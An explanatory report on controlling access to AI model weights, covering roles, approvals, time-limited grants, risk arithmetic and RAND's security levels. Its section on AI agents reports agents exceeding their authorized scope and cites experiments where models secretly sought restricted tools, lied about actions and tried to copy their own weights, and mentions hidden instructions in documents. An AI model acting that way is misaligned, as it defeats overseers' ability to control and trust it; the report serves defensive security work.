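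With a machine identity, the researcher needs permission only to start the run. The run can read its training data and save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made at intervals in case it crashes. It cannot read other models or send files outside the cluster. Its credentials can still be short-lived, because a service can renew them until the run ends, checking each time that it is still active. If the credentials last an hour, the service renews them about 1,000 times over six weeks. Teleport sells a program that does this kind of renewal for automated services.

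People and machines can have different time limits on the same network. Tailscale, which makes private-network software, shows customers how to require people to have an active login session without interrupting connections between machines.

Machine identities carry their own risk, because anyone who controls a program also controls its access. If a researcher can edit the training code without review, she can add a line that copies the checkpoints elsewhere, and the storage system will record only an authorized run reading its own files. Narrow permissions for the run must therefore be combined with code review and limits on where the cluster can send data.

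### Roles at a model developer

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes limiting the number of people who can access weights unilaterally. Developers would do their usual machine learning work through interfaces built to support it, and security engineers could concentrate on protecting those interfaces.

One such interface would compute gradients, which show how much a result changes when each number it depends on changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, and researchers use them to find which parts of a model influenced an answer.

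The table below shows how a hypothetical developer might divide access. "On request" means a time-limited grant with a colleague's approval. An inference engineer keeps trained models running for users, and an interpretability researcher studies how a model computes its answers.

| Role | Query the model | Run gradients through an interface | Read raw weights | Copy weights | Change access policy |
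|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Yes | Yes | No, only the run's machine identity | On request | No |
| Inference engineer | Yes | No | On request, for debugging | On request, to approved clusters | No |
| Interpretability researcher | Yes | Yes | On request, in a sealed environment | No | No |
| Outside evaluator | Yes, until a fixed date | On request | No | No | No |
| Infrastructure administrator | No | No | No | Encrypted files only | Proposes changes |
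| Security reviewer | No | No | No | No | Approves changes |

Interpretability researchers' access to raw weights is the hardest to narrow. Much of their research needs only the model's activations and gradients, which an interface can supply, but some examines the weights directly, for instance by breaking a weight matrix into simpler parts. Researchers developing a new method also cannot tell the interface's builders in advance which operations they will need.

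The developer could let a researcher work on a smaller or older model first, where a theft would do less harm. When a method has proved useful, engineers can add it to the interface. For work that needs the newest model's weights, the researcher's code can run next to them in a sealed environment with no internet connection, and only small results can leave, after they have been checked. This is slower than working freely, and the checks may discourage exploratory research. Refusing all such requests might mean losing safety research that depends on them, but granting the whole team standing access would greatly increase the number of people who could steal the model. RAND also proposes capping the number of people with this kind of access.

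The gradient interface needs limits too, because gradients can reveal weights. If part of a model computes y = 2x₁ + 5x₂, where 2 and 5 are the weights, then raising x₁ by one raises y by 2, and raising x₂ by one raises y by 5. The gradient of y with respect to the inputs is therefore (2, 5), the same numbers as the weights. Real models combine many such parts with other operations, but someone who can request the gradient of any part separately can recover its weights one row at a time. The interface should therefore restrict which gradients it returns and how much data each researcher can take out. A daily limit of a few gigabytes would make copying a full set of weights this way very slow.

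It is difficult to keep raw weights from the infrastructure administrator. He can move files and repair servers without seeing the weights if the files are encrypted and someone else controls the keys. But a running model needs decrypted weights, and an administrator of the machine it runs on might be able to read them from memory. The developer can use processors that encrypt memory so that even administrators can't read it, or require a second person's approval before anyone logs in to such a machine.

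Inference engineers deploy models often, so a reviewed program with its own identity can routinely copy the weights to approved clusters, and engineers request approval only for unusual cases.

An outside evaluator can usually test the model by querying it. Some tests check whether further training brings out dangerous abilities, and the evaluator can run that training through an interface that doesn't release the resulting weights. The evaluator's access should end when the contract does. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes a similar arrangement for outside companies that work in a customer's account. Their access ends automatically after the approved period, and the customer can end it sooner if the work is done or a security concern arises.

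The security reviewer approves changes to the access policy and therefore gets no access to the model.

### How roles grow too broad

A table like this becomes outdated quickly. An engineer who moves from training to inference needs new permissions on the first day and will complain if they are missing, but her old permissions tend to stay because nobody complains about them. If she then moves to interpretability research, she may have the permissions of three rows at once.

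Copying permissions from one employee to another spreads excess access. A manager who doesn't know exactly what a new employee needs may ask for "the same access as Dana", which includes everything Dana has collected over five years.

An exception made for one person can give access to everyone with the same role. If one of 40 engineers who share a role urgently needs to export a file, adding the export permission to the role solves the problem in a minute, but it also gives the permission to the other 39.

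Software can make such additions easier. In February 2026, Google Cloud gave all customers a feature that lets users who already have authority over access grant themselves missing permissions directly from an error message, according to its *IAM release notes*. The feature encourages these users to treat a refusal as a problem to fix, when the policy may be working as intended.

Time-limited grants alone do not solve the problem, because eligibility can grow in the same way. Under a US military configuration guide, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), inspectors must report any privileged role in Microsoft's service that someone holds permanently. The recommended fix is to make the person eligible for the role instead. An organization could pass this check while leaving hundreds of people permanently eligible for powerful roles.

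Keeping rules narrow also means managing more of them. In the forum thread *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, an engineer explains that his organization has a separate entitlement for each project to keep access specific, and asks how others help employees find the right one. Employees who can't find it are likely to ask for something broader.

Someone also has to be responsible for narrowing roles. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined what AI developers have published about controls on AI systems they use internally. The documents describe access controls in some detail but do not name anyone in charge of the access policy. Code review checks each change separately, so it can miss the combined effect of many small ones. Carlucci and colleagues also found a named authority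 that could widen an AI system's deployment before an audit, but none that could narrow it. They caution that companies may have such people without saying so publicly.

Separation-of-duty constraints keep one person from combining roles in the most dangerous ways. A static constraint bars anyone from ever holding two particular roles, such as infrastructure administrator and security reviewer. A dynamic constraint lets a person hold both roles but not use both on the same request, so an engineer may approve colleagues' exports but not her own. The static constraint has to cover the roles a person is eligible to activate as well as those already active. Otherwise, someone could activate the administrator role on Monday to propose a change and the reviewer role on Tuesday to approve it.

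Usage-based trimming compares the permissions people have with those they use. Google Cloud has a tool that finds excessive permissions, and it suggests turning a permanent role into an entitlement instead of removing it. This is a good compromise for rare tasks. An engineer who restores backups once a year would appear not to need that permission, but removing it could cause problems in a crisis. Trimming can also miss a permission that someone uses every day but that is broader than the job requires.

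In a periodic review, a person confirms that each role is still necessary. Microsoft includes such reviews in its service. A manager with 200 entries to check may simply approve them all. Shorter lists help, and so does a rule that access ends unless someone confirms it. A change of job is a better time for review than a fixed date, because the old permissions become unnecessary that day. The NSA's experience after the Snowden leak suggests that asking for fresh justifications may not be enough.

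### Access for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, increasingly have their own access. Google Cloud has added agent identities to its overview's list of accounts that can receive temporary roles. An agent should have its own identity for the same reasons a training run should, and also so that an administrator can stop it without locking out the employee it works for.

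An agent should receive only the permissions that its task requires and that the person delegating the task already has. These are usually much narrower than the person's own permissions. For example, a researcher who can read experiment logs and start training runs might ask an agent to find out why a run failed. The task requires the logs and the cluster's hardware records, but she isn't allowed to see the hardware records. The agent should get access only to the logs, because it doesn't need to start runs and shouldn't let her read records she can't read herself.

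A common mistake with an agent that serves a whole company is to let it answer every request using its own broad permissions. An employee can then ask it for a file that she cannot open herself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the agent has to check each request against the permissions of the employee who made it.

Agents at several AI developers exceeded their authorized scope in 2026. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organizations should treat AI models as potential insiders. They point out that most US government rules on insider risk were written for "a person", so programs based on them may not cover AI models. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behavior should make it lose access.

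Much of the evidence Pistillo and colleagues present comes from experiments in which models secretly tried to reach restricted tools, lied about their actions or tried to copy their own weights. They acknowledge that these controlled tests do not show that models will act this way in normal use. Narrow access is still justified without that evidence, because an agent can also make a mistake or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads. Shah and colleagues likewise propose treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, so that access controls and monitoring limit the harm if training has failed to make it safe.

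Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Agents can act much faster than employees, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. The threat of dismissal or prosecution, which deters some employees, may have no effect on an agent. But a developer can record everything an agent does and withdraw its access at any time without being unfair to anyone.

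An hour is a short grant for an engineer, but an agent may be able to take thousands of actions in that time, so an agent's grant should end with its task and also limit how much it can do. Approval by another agent is weak protection if both run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake or follow the same hidden instruction. Requests that involve weights should therefore go to a person.

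Revocation has the same gaps for agents as for people. Keycard, which sells access control for agents, explains in *Revoke access* that an agent's existing token keeps working after an administrator revokes the grant behind it. An application that asks for a new credential on every call loses access at its next call, while one that stores a token keeps access until the token expires. The administrator must separately revoke any token the agent has received from an outside service such as GitHub.

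## Calculations: how much risk the rules remove

Simple calculations can show how the three rules affect one another and which changes matter most. The probabilities used here are round, illustrative guesses, so the results are not estimates of how likely theft is at any real company. Other values can change which rule looks stronger.

### The number of eligible people

Suppose N people are eligible to copy a model's weights. Let p be the probability that any one of them turns malicious, or loses control of their account to an outsider, within a year. Assume that these events are independent, so that one case doesn't make another more likely. All N people then stay safe with probability (1 − p)^N. If one person can copy the weights alone, the probability that at least one person or account could steal them is

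1 − (1 − p)^N.

Under two-person approval, a thief needs both a requester and an approver, so a single bad person is not enough. The probability of exactly one bad person is Np(1 − p)^(N−1), because any of the N people could be the bad one while the other N − 1 stay safe. Subtracting this case leaves the probability that at least two are available:

1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

The table gives the results for p = 1%. The last row covers the stricter rule with two approvers besides the requester.

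| People needed | 100 eligible | 20 eligible |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 18% |
| Two | 26% | 1.7% |
| Three | 7.9% | 0.1% |

Two-person approval among 100 people (26%) can therefore be weaker than single-person access among 20 (18%). A developer that adds an approval step but leaves everyone eligible may reduce risk less than one that only shortens the list of people with access.

The two measures also strengthen each other. In the table, narrowing the list divides the risk by 3.5 without approval and by nearly 16 with it. The reductions would be larger if Np, which is 1 for the larger group, were small. The chance that the list includes at least one bad person would then be about Np, and the chance that it includes at least two would be about (Np)²/2, so cutting the list to a fifth would divide the first chance by five and the second by 25.

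Which measure is stronger depends on p. If p is 0.1% instead of 1%, two-person approval among 100 people gives a risk of 0.46% and single-person access among 20 gives 2.0%, so approval is stronger. The two are equal at a p of about 0.5%. A company that trusts its staff and login security should therefore expect more from approval, while one that doubts them should shorten the access list first.

A developer that cannot reduce the number of requesters can still limit the number of approvers. Suppose 100 people may only request access and five others may only approve it. Theft then requires a bad person in each group, and the probability of that is 63% × 4.9%, or 3.1%. But the five approvers have to handle everyone's requests and may read each one less carefully.

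These figures probably overstate the danger from employees who conspire. Two malicious colleagues have to find each other, and anyone who proposes a theft to the wrong person risks being reported. An outsider who controls two accounts doesn't have this problem. For stolen accounts, the figures assume that each theft is independent, which is doubtful because one phishing email sent to the whole team may compromise several accounts at once.

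### Honest approvers who make mistakes

A thief without an accomplice can try to fool an honest colleague. Let a be the probability that an honest approver accepts a bad request, and suppose a = 10%. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) uses the same figure in a worked example. A technician has a 1% chance of forgetting to put a backup generator back into service, and an inspector has a 10% chance of not noticing, so the chance that the error occurs and goes unnoticed is 0.1%. But that inspector is looking for an accident, and a thief who designs a request to look routine may succeed more than 10% of the time.

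A thief whose request is refused can ask someone else. If he asks k approvers in turn, they all refuse with probability (1 − a)^k, so he succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a)^k.

If each of five approvers has an independent 10% chance of approving a bad request (a = 10%), someone who keeps asking until one approves will succeed 41% of the time.

The calculation holds only if none of the five approvers knows about the earlier refusals. An approver who sees that a colleague rejected the same request an hour ago will probably read it more carefully. If that knowledge lowers the later approvers' miss rate to 2%, the thief's chance falls from 41% to 17%. If the first refusal closes the request for good, the chance stays at 10%. The system therefore has to show refusals to later approvers and should match requests by requester and resource. Otherwise the thief can reword a refused request and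 submit it under a new number.

Some approval systems notify a whole group and act on the first approval. If all five members review the request and refusals don't count, the thief again has a 41% chance of success, but now needs only one request. Requiring two approvals from the same group lowers the chance to 8.1%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.9%. Amazon Web Services uses three of five as its example for approval teams.

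The risks from collusion and deception can be added. Assume that two bad people always succeed and that a lone one tries once a year. Among 20 people with p = 1%, the chance of exactly one bad person is 16.5%. If that person asks one approver, deception adds 1.7 percentage points to the 1.7% from collusion, for a total of 3.3% after rounding. If they can ask five approvers in turn, the total is 8.5%. Among 100 people, the total is 30% with one approver and 42% with five. When the list is short, the quality of the approvals accounts for a much larger share of the remaining risk, so a developer that has narrowed its roles should work on approval quality next.

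### Approvers who make the same mistake

If two people must approve each request and each misses 10% of bad requests, the chance that both miss a bad request is 1%, but only if their mistakes are independent. Swain and Guttmann show how large the error can be otherwise, using the example of two valves that an operator must reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the operator forgets each valve 1 time in 100. If these mistakes were independent, he would forget both 1 time in 10,000. But if the valves are side by side and forgetting one means forgetting the other, he forgets both 1 time in 100.

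Their handbook has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. Let c be the probability that a second approver misses a bad request that the first has already missed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas have the form

c = d + (1 − d)a,

where d is the degree of dependence (THERP is the name of the handbook's method). One way to read the formula is that the second approver repeats the first one's mistake with probability d and otherwise judges the request afresh. For a miss rate of 10%, the results are:

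| Dependence | d | Formula for c | c | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | a | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19a)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6a)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + a)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

A fully independent second approver stops 90% of the bad requests that get past the first. That share falls to 45% with high dependence and to zero with complete dependence.

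Even low dependence between approvers limits how much careful approvers can reduce the risk. If training cuts each person's miss rate from 10% to 1%, two independent approvers both miss 0.01% of bad requests. With low dependence, both miss about 0.06%, because c, the chance that the second approver misses a bad request the first has missed, can never fall below 5%.

Little evidence supports the five values of d. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has since developed another method for examining how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

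Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of d from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. Their eight example pairs of actions gave values from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's "moderate" level. These estimates are weak evidence about approvers, partly because the same student performed both actions, whereas approval involves two people. Each estimate also rests on 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, and the values are probably too high because every pair in the list failed together at least once. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different windows of the control display, which suggests that approvers who look at different information may be less likely to share a mistake.

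### Sagan's argument about redundancy

A second approver is a form of redundancy, the engineering term for having extra components that can do the same job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire for three reasons, each of which has a counterpart in approval systems.

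One risk of adding components is the common-mode error, a single fault that defeats all of them together. A second aircraft engine keeps the plane flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, a new guard or approver might be working for the attackers, so the risk rises with N, the number of people who may approve. Requiring more approvals from a group of the same size doesn't add to this risk.

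A shared fault also limits how much extra approvals can reduce risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over the login system and with it every account. For 20 people with p = 1%, this raises the risk from 1.7% to 2.7% under two-person approval and from 0.1% to 1.1% under three-person approval. With three-person approval, nearly all of the risk comes from the login system, so requiring a fourth person would make almost no difference.

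The software that counts approvals is another shared component. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, observes that redundant parts need something to coordinate them, and that duplicating the coordinator creates a need for another coordinator, so some part of the system has to work without a backup.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to do the job. Enough shirking can cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose someone who approves alone misses 10% of bad requests. If two approvers each miss 20%, and their errors are independent, 4% of bad requests get past both, which is still an improvement. If each misses 32%, about 10% get past both, so the second approver adds only delay. If they are any less careful, two approvers are worse than one. The break-even point would be below 32% if the two tended to miss the same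 requests.

The third is overcompensation. People who feel safer take greater risks, which can cancel the benefit of the protection. A developer that limits single-person access to 20 employees might introduce two-person approval and then feel secure enough to make 100 employees eligible. With p = 1%, its risk would rise from 18% to 26%.

Several replies disputed how widely Sagan's argument applies. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) showed that Sagan's figures depend heavily on an assumption about shirking. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and the guards' combined effectiveness rose well above Sagan's peak and did not collapse. With a multiplier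 of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100%. No public data showed which version was right. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule. National Security Agency sites with only one administrator did not have enough people for one.

Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to nuclear security in *Redundancy and nuclear security*. Ghaffarzadegan explains in *How a System Backfires* that the objection rests on doubt that each guard can perform the whole required function, as a spare engine can. The objection is weaker for approvals, because any one approver can block a request.

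Ghaffarzadegan also simulated a security force that keeps hiring guards when people feel unsafe. In the simulation, common-mode errors made security decline, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself but left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. These results show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but they are not independent evidence for it, because Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation mostly on Sagan's hypotheses.

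In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman also separated related failures into two kinds that need different remedies. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes the next, as when an approver accepts a request because a colleague already has. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside the components affects both. Downer describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash in 1982. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. A forged ticket can similarly mislead two approvers who both rely on it.

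An earlier approval may make the next approver less careful, so a developer can reduce cascading mistakes by hiding it until that person has decided. Refusals should remain visible because they make later approvers more careful. Approvers also need separate sources of information to guard against external causes that could mislead them both. For example, one could check the ticket while the other calls the owner of the destination cluster. The two should also use separately managed devices and report to different managers. If each has a named part of the request to check, neither can assume that the other has done it.

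These measures fit the conclusion of Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*. They found that the value of redundancy depends on how prevalent common causes are, how many components there are, and what the extra ones cost. They therefore recommended reducing the common causes instead of rejecting redundancy, which seems right for approvals too. Sagan's argument is a good reason to check for shared causes before multiplying miss rates, but it doesn't show that one approver is generally safer than two.

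### How long access is open

Suppose an engineer receives ten four-hour grants a year. She has access for 40 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.46% of the time, compared with 100% under standing access. An intruder who enters her account at a random moment and leaves at once has a 0.46% chance of finding a grant active.

Most of the benefit disappears if the intruder can wait. Suppose grants start at random at an average rate of r per day, and he stays for D days. He meets a grant if one starts during his stay or started shortly before it and is still active. If each grant lasts L days, the relevant period is D + L, and the probability of meeting at least one grant is

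1 − exp(−r(D + L)).

Here r is 10/365 and L is one-sixth of a day. The probability is about 3% for a stay of one day, passes 50% after about 25 days, and is about 56% for 30 days. Much of the protection that the time limit appears to provide therefore comes from detecting intruders quickly.

Against a patient intruder, the number of grants matters much more than their length. Shortening each grant from four hours to one leaves the intruder's chance of gaining access within 30 days at 56%, because the intruder is waiting for a grant to begin. Halving the number of grants to five a year lowers that chance to 34%. A developer could reduce the number of grants by moving routine work to reviewed programs or to interfaces that limit what data can leave, so that engineers rarely need a grant.

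An intruder has better odds on a shared machine. If 20 engineers use the same server for their grants, there are 200 grants a year, and an intruder who is there for a single day has about a 47% chance of encountering one. The formula also assumes that grants start at random times. In practice, they cluster in working hours and around large projects, and an intruder who reads the team's calendar can choose when to enter.

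An intruder may not have to wait for the engineer to activate her role. If she can activate it without approval, an intruder who has her second factor can too, and his chance of gaining access rises from 3% to 100%. If activation requires approval and the approver misses 10% of bad requests, an intruder who makes one request during a one-day stay has about a 13% chance of gaining access, either through that request or through a grant the engineer obtained herself. Most of that chance comes from the request, so the time limit adds little protection unless the approval behind it is reliable. A malicious employee has an even greater advantage, since she can choose when to ask and may have a legitimate reason for access that hides the theft.

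A four-hour limit alone would also not stop someone from copying a model whose weights take up a few terabytes. At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy, and four hours is enough for 18 terabytes.

Limiting the transfer speed makes the time limit more useful. To keep one terabyte from leaving within four hours, the developer has to hold the connection below about 0.56 gigabits per second. A limit of 0.1 gigabits per second stretches the transfer to 22 hours. But even at that speed, an insider could copy a different part during each of her ten grants and take out 1.8 terabytes in a year. The system therefore has to count how much each person has taken across all grants.

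Expiry has a clearer advantage over periodic review in removing permissions that people no longer need. Swain and Guttmann give a formula for how long an error lasts when periodic checks may miss it. For the generator, a check after 96 hours with a 5% miss rate reduces the average outage from 168 hours to 104.4, which is 96 + 5% of 168. By the same reasoning, a permission that becomes unnecessary just after a quarterly review lasts on average 90 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 180 days if each later review has a 50% chance of missing it. A four-hour grant ends the same day even if nobody reviews it.

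### Unknown inputs and adaptive attackers

These calculations can't determine the real values of p and a. A company can't easily learn p from its own history, because thefts are rare and some may go undiscovered. Suppose it has had 100 eligible employees for three years and knows of no case. If p were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The record is weak evidence against a p of 1% and barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%. Yet the risk under two-person approval among 100 people is 26% if p is 1% and only 0.46% if p is 0.1%.

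Sagan told Stanford News in 2017 that it is a common error to assume background checks solve the insider problem. Approvers may not be safer than the people they check. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Guards differ from approvers in many ways, but the figure is a reason not to set p to zero for people whose job is to protect something.

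The miss rate a is easier to measure, because a security team can send approvers bad requests and count how many they accept. The team needs many tests, because approvers with a miss rate of 10% still have a 4% chance of refusing all 30 bad requests in a test of that size. Experiments on approvers provide some measured rates, though conditions at an AI developer may differ. Bunn recommended similar exercises for guards and noted that people behave differently when they know a test is under way. The same applies to approvers, so the tests have to arrive unannounced among ordinary requests.

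Even accurate values would describe an average request, and an attacker can choose one that is more likely to be approved. Suppose four approvers each miss 5% of bad requests and a fifth misses 30%. Their average is 10%, but a thief familiar with the team will ask the fifth. He can also wait until the team is busy, or look for a route that requires no approval. Engineers developed the handbook's formulas for accidents, in which nobody is trying to make the checks fail together.

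For this reason, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security for the nuclear weapons complex. The method combines the probabilities of individual failures into an overall risk, as these calculations do. The committee still recommended some of its tools for understanding risk, along with creative ways of generating attack scenarios. Similarly, AI developers could use arithmetic to compare designs. With the five uneven approvers, for instance, assigning each request to one of them at random would cut the thief's chance on a single request from 30% to 10%, though the person assigned might know less about the work. Developers could also use mock attackers to find routes that the arithmetic omits.

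## Expert judgement: what security panels and standards ask for

Nobody has measured the probabilities used in these calculations, so AI developers who write access rules must rely largely on the opinions of security specialists. RAND collected such opinions for its 2024 report on protecting model weights, and later proposals build on that report's framework.

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior information security staff at companies developing the most advanced AI models, six held other senior positions at such companies, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organizations. Six were government national security staff who specialized in information security, six were prominent in the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. More than half had worked at AI developers and knew how researchers use weights, but many of them would have had to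 work under any restrictions they recommended.

The experts rated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each attack in the catalog, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level where the attack it stops was feasible (a score above 1). RAND revised the results over several rounds of consultation, looking for reasonable compromises where experts disagreed. It describes this last stage as general engagement with the experts' comments, not a strict formula, so the numbers in its access rules are also compromises.

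### RAND's rules for access to weights

Under RAND's SL2, the whole development team that works with the weights would have access to them. Members would have to confirm their identity with a hardware key for every interaction, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since they last did so. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

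At SL3, the number of people allowed depends on how much they could take:

| Kind of access | Who may have it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | The public, indirectly | Monitoring and limits on queries |
| Run any code on the weights, with limited output | Up to 100 people | A cap on how much data can leave |
| Work directly with the weights on an isolated network | Up to 50 people | No outside connections, and no storage devices in or out |
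| Copy the full weights | Up to 20 people | Several people approve each copy |

Nobody has persistent access at SL3. RAND's examples are permissions that people must renew periodically and code viewed through a web page instead of copied to their own machines. RAND sets no renewal period, so a four-hour grant and an annual renewal could both meet the rule. A developer that chose annual renewal would get very little of the protection described in the calculations.

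RAND calls for at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, such as the program that controls access to the weights. Read literally, this means two approvers besides the author, though RAND does not say whether the author counts. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the rule, whether through a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files, or a flaw in the software. It also calls for security staff to review every sensitive action before it takes effect, and accepts that this may cause significant delay.

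The strictest rule covers copies of the full weights, for instance to set up a new data center. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy. They approve a fixed number of copies, all of which must stay within the access-control system. An executive is harder for a researcher to pressure than a close colleague is, but may know less about whether the new data center needs the model. A close colleague may also have noticed that something is wrong with the requester. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of the cases. It therefore seems best for the approvers to include both an executive and someone who works with the requester.

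At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours between when someone proposes a change to the code that guards the weights and when it gets final approval. An attacker who controls several employees' computers could otherwise propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The delay gives other people time to see the change and block it. Requiring more than two approvers would only partly solve this problem, since an attacker who has stolen two accounts may well have stolen three. The waiting period matters little for planned changes, but it would also delay an urgent repair.

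### Limiting how much can leave

Approval limits who may use the weights, but an approved person might still steal them. RAND therefore wants even authorized users at SL3 to work through interfaces that make copying difficult, and it gives developers three options.

The first is a small set of functions that the security team has checked. These are hard to design safely. If a function returns even a single weight, for example, an engineer could call it billions of times and collect the whole model.

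The second option is an output-limited interface. A researcher sends any code and data to a server that holds the weights, and the server returns her results through a separate channel limited to, for example, 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. She can run an experiment that reads every weight, as long as the output is small. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND suggests keeping the total output below about 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

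A thief doesn't need the full terabyte. Engineers can often store each weight in 4 bits with decent results, which would shrink a model stored at 16 bits to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of specialized parts called experts, some of which might be useful without the rest. If a quarter of the weights were enough, at 4 bits each, the thief would need only one-sixteenth of the original data, or about 63 gigabytes (GB). At 400 KB an hour, this would still take almost 18 years. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, and preferably smaller still.

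RAND's example figures are not consistent with each other. It equates the hourly limit of 400 KB with about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is nearly 900. It also suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, which averages about 3,000 bits per second. One dishonest researcher with that allowance would need more than five years to take 63 GB. But RAND would allow up to 50 such accounts, and an outsider who controlled all of them could take 63 GB in less than six weeks. Together the accounts could export 600 GB a year, 60 times the suggested 1 percent ceiling for a one-terabyte model. Staying under the ceiling would limit each of the 50 researchers to about 200 MB a year. A developer should therefore start from a limit on total output and divide it among its researchers.

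The third option is an isolated computer or network. Engineers there can run any code and see unlimited output, but they can't connect anything to the machines or carry devices in or out of the room. This suits work that can't be done through a narrow channel. It costs more, and RAND warns that it may become harder over time to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

Output limits and approval depend on each other. If researchers could already download the weights, a thief could take them without requesting a copy. With the limits in place, an approved copy is the only practical way to move a full model. But anyone who could edit the interface's code single-handedly could raise the limit, so changes to that code need approval as well. At SL4, RAND calls for the limit to be enforced in hardware on every network connection, for instance with cables that cannot carry more data, so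 that a software administrator cannot remove it.

The experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The effect probably depends on the kind of work. A researcher who measures a model's accuracy needs only a few numbers, while one who examines its internal activity may want gigabytes. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives users full access to the weights and so does not satisfy any of its three options. Much of this software would have to change before a developer could meet SL3.

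The limits also work only for large models. RAND says the approach might "cease to be tenable" if much smaller models became dangerous. At 400 KB an hour, someone could copy out a dangerous one-gigabyte model in about 100 days, and one researcher could take it within a single monthly allowance.

### How few people should have access?

The experts also disagreed about how many people a developer should authorize to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND reports these positions without the reasoning behind them, but its other findings offer support for both.

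The main argument for drastically cutting the number of people with access is that an attacker can recruit loyal employees. According to RAND, a foreign agency can hide its identity and aims, for example by telling an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the files will go to a campaign for openness. It can also threaten an employee's family, or persuade the employee to break a small rule and then threaten to report it. Some agencies train candidates before they apply for a job. Every additional person with access gives the agency another target, and a background check at hiring cannot rule out later blackmail. The earlier calculations also favor a short access list, especially when two people must approve each request.

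However, cutting the number of people with access may be unnecessary if the remaining users cannot copy what they work with. It may also be infeasible while common research tools require full access. And it could be very disruptive, because a team of several hundred researchers would depend on a few colleagues to run its experiments. At the two highest security levels, RAND's experts most disputed the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

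RAND argues that more constrained interfaces can ease this trade-off significantly, because they let many people work with a model while few can copy it. Of RAND's three caps, only the limit of 20 people who can make copies is close to the low tens. If output limits work, the 100 people subject to them add much less risk than 100 people with direct access would, so the case for a drastic cut seems to apply mainly to those who can make copies. But the experts also disagreed about whether output limits work.

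Outside evaluators also count toward these numbers. RAND bars third-party services from the weights at SL3 and all third parties at SL4. An evaluator can still query the model, and one of RAND's checked interfaces would allow the further training that some tests need. RAND reserves this interface for trusted researchers, so a developer would have to decide whether an outside evaluator can qualify as a trusted researcher.

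### The draft standard for the highest level

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. It worked with about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data center companies. Its first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, appeared in March 2026 and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The measures are meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

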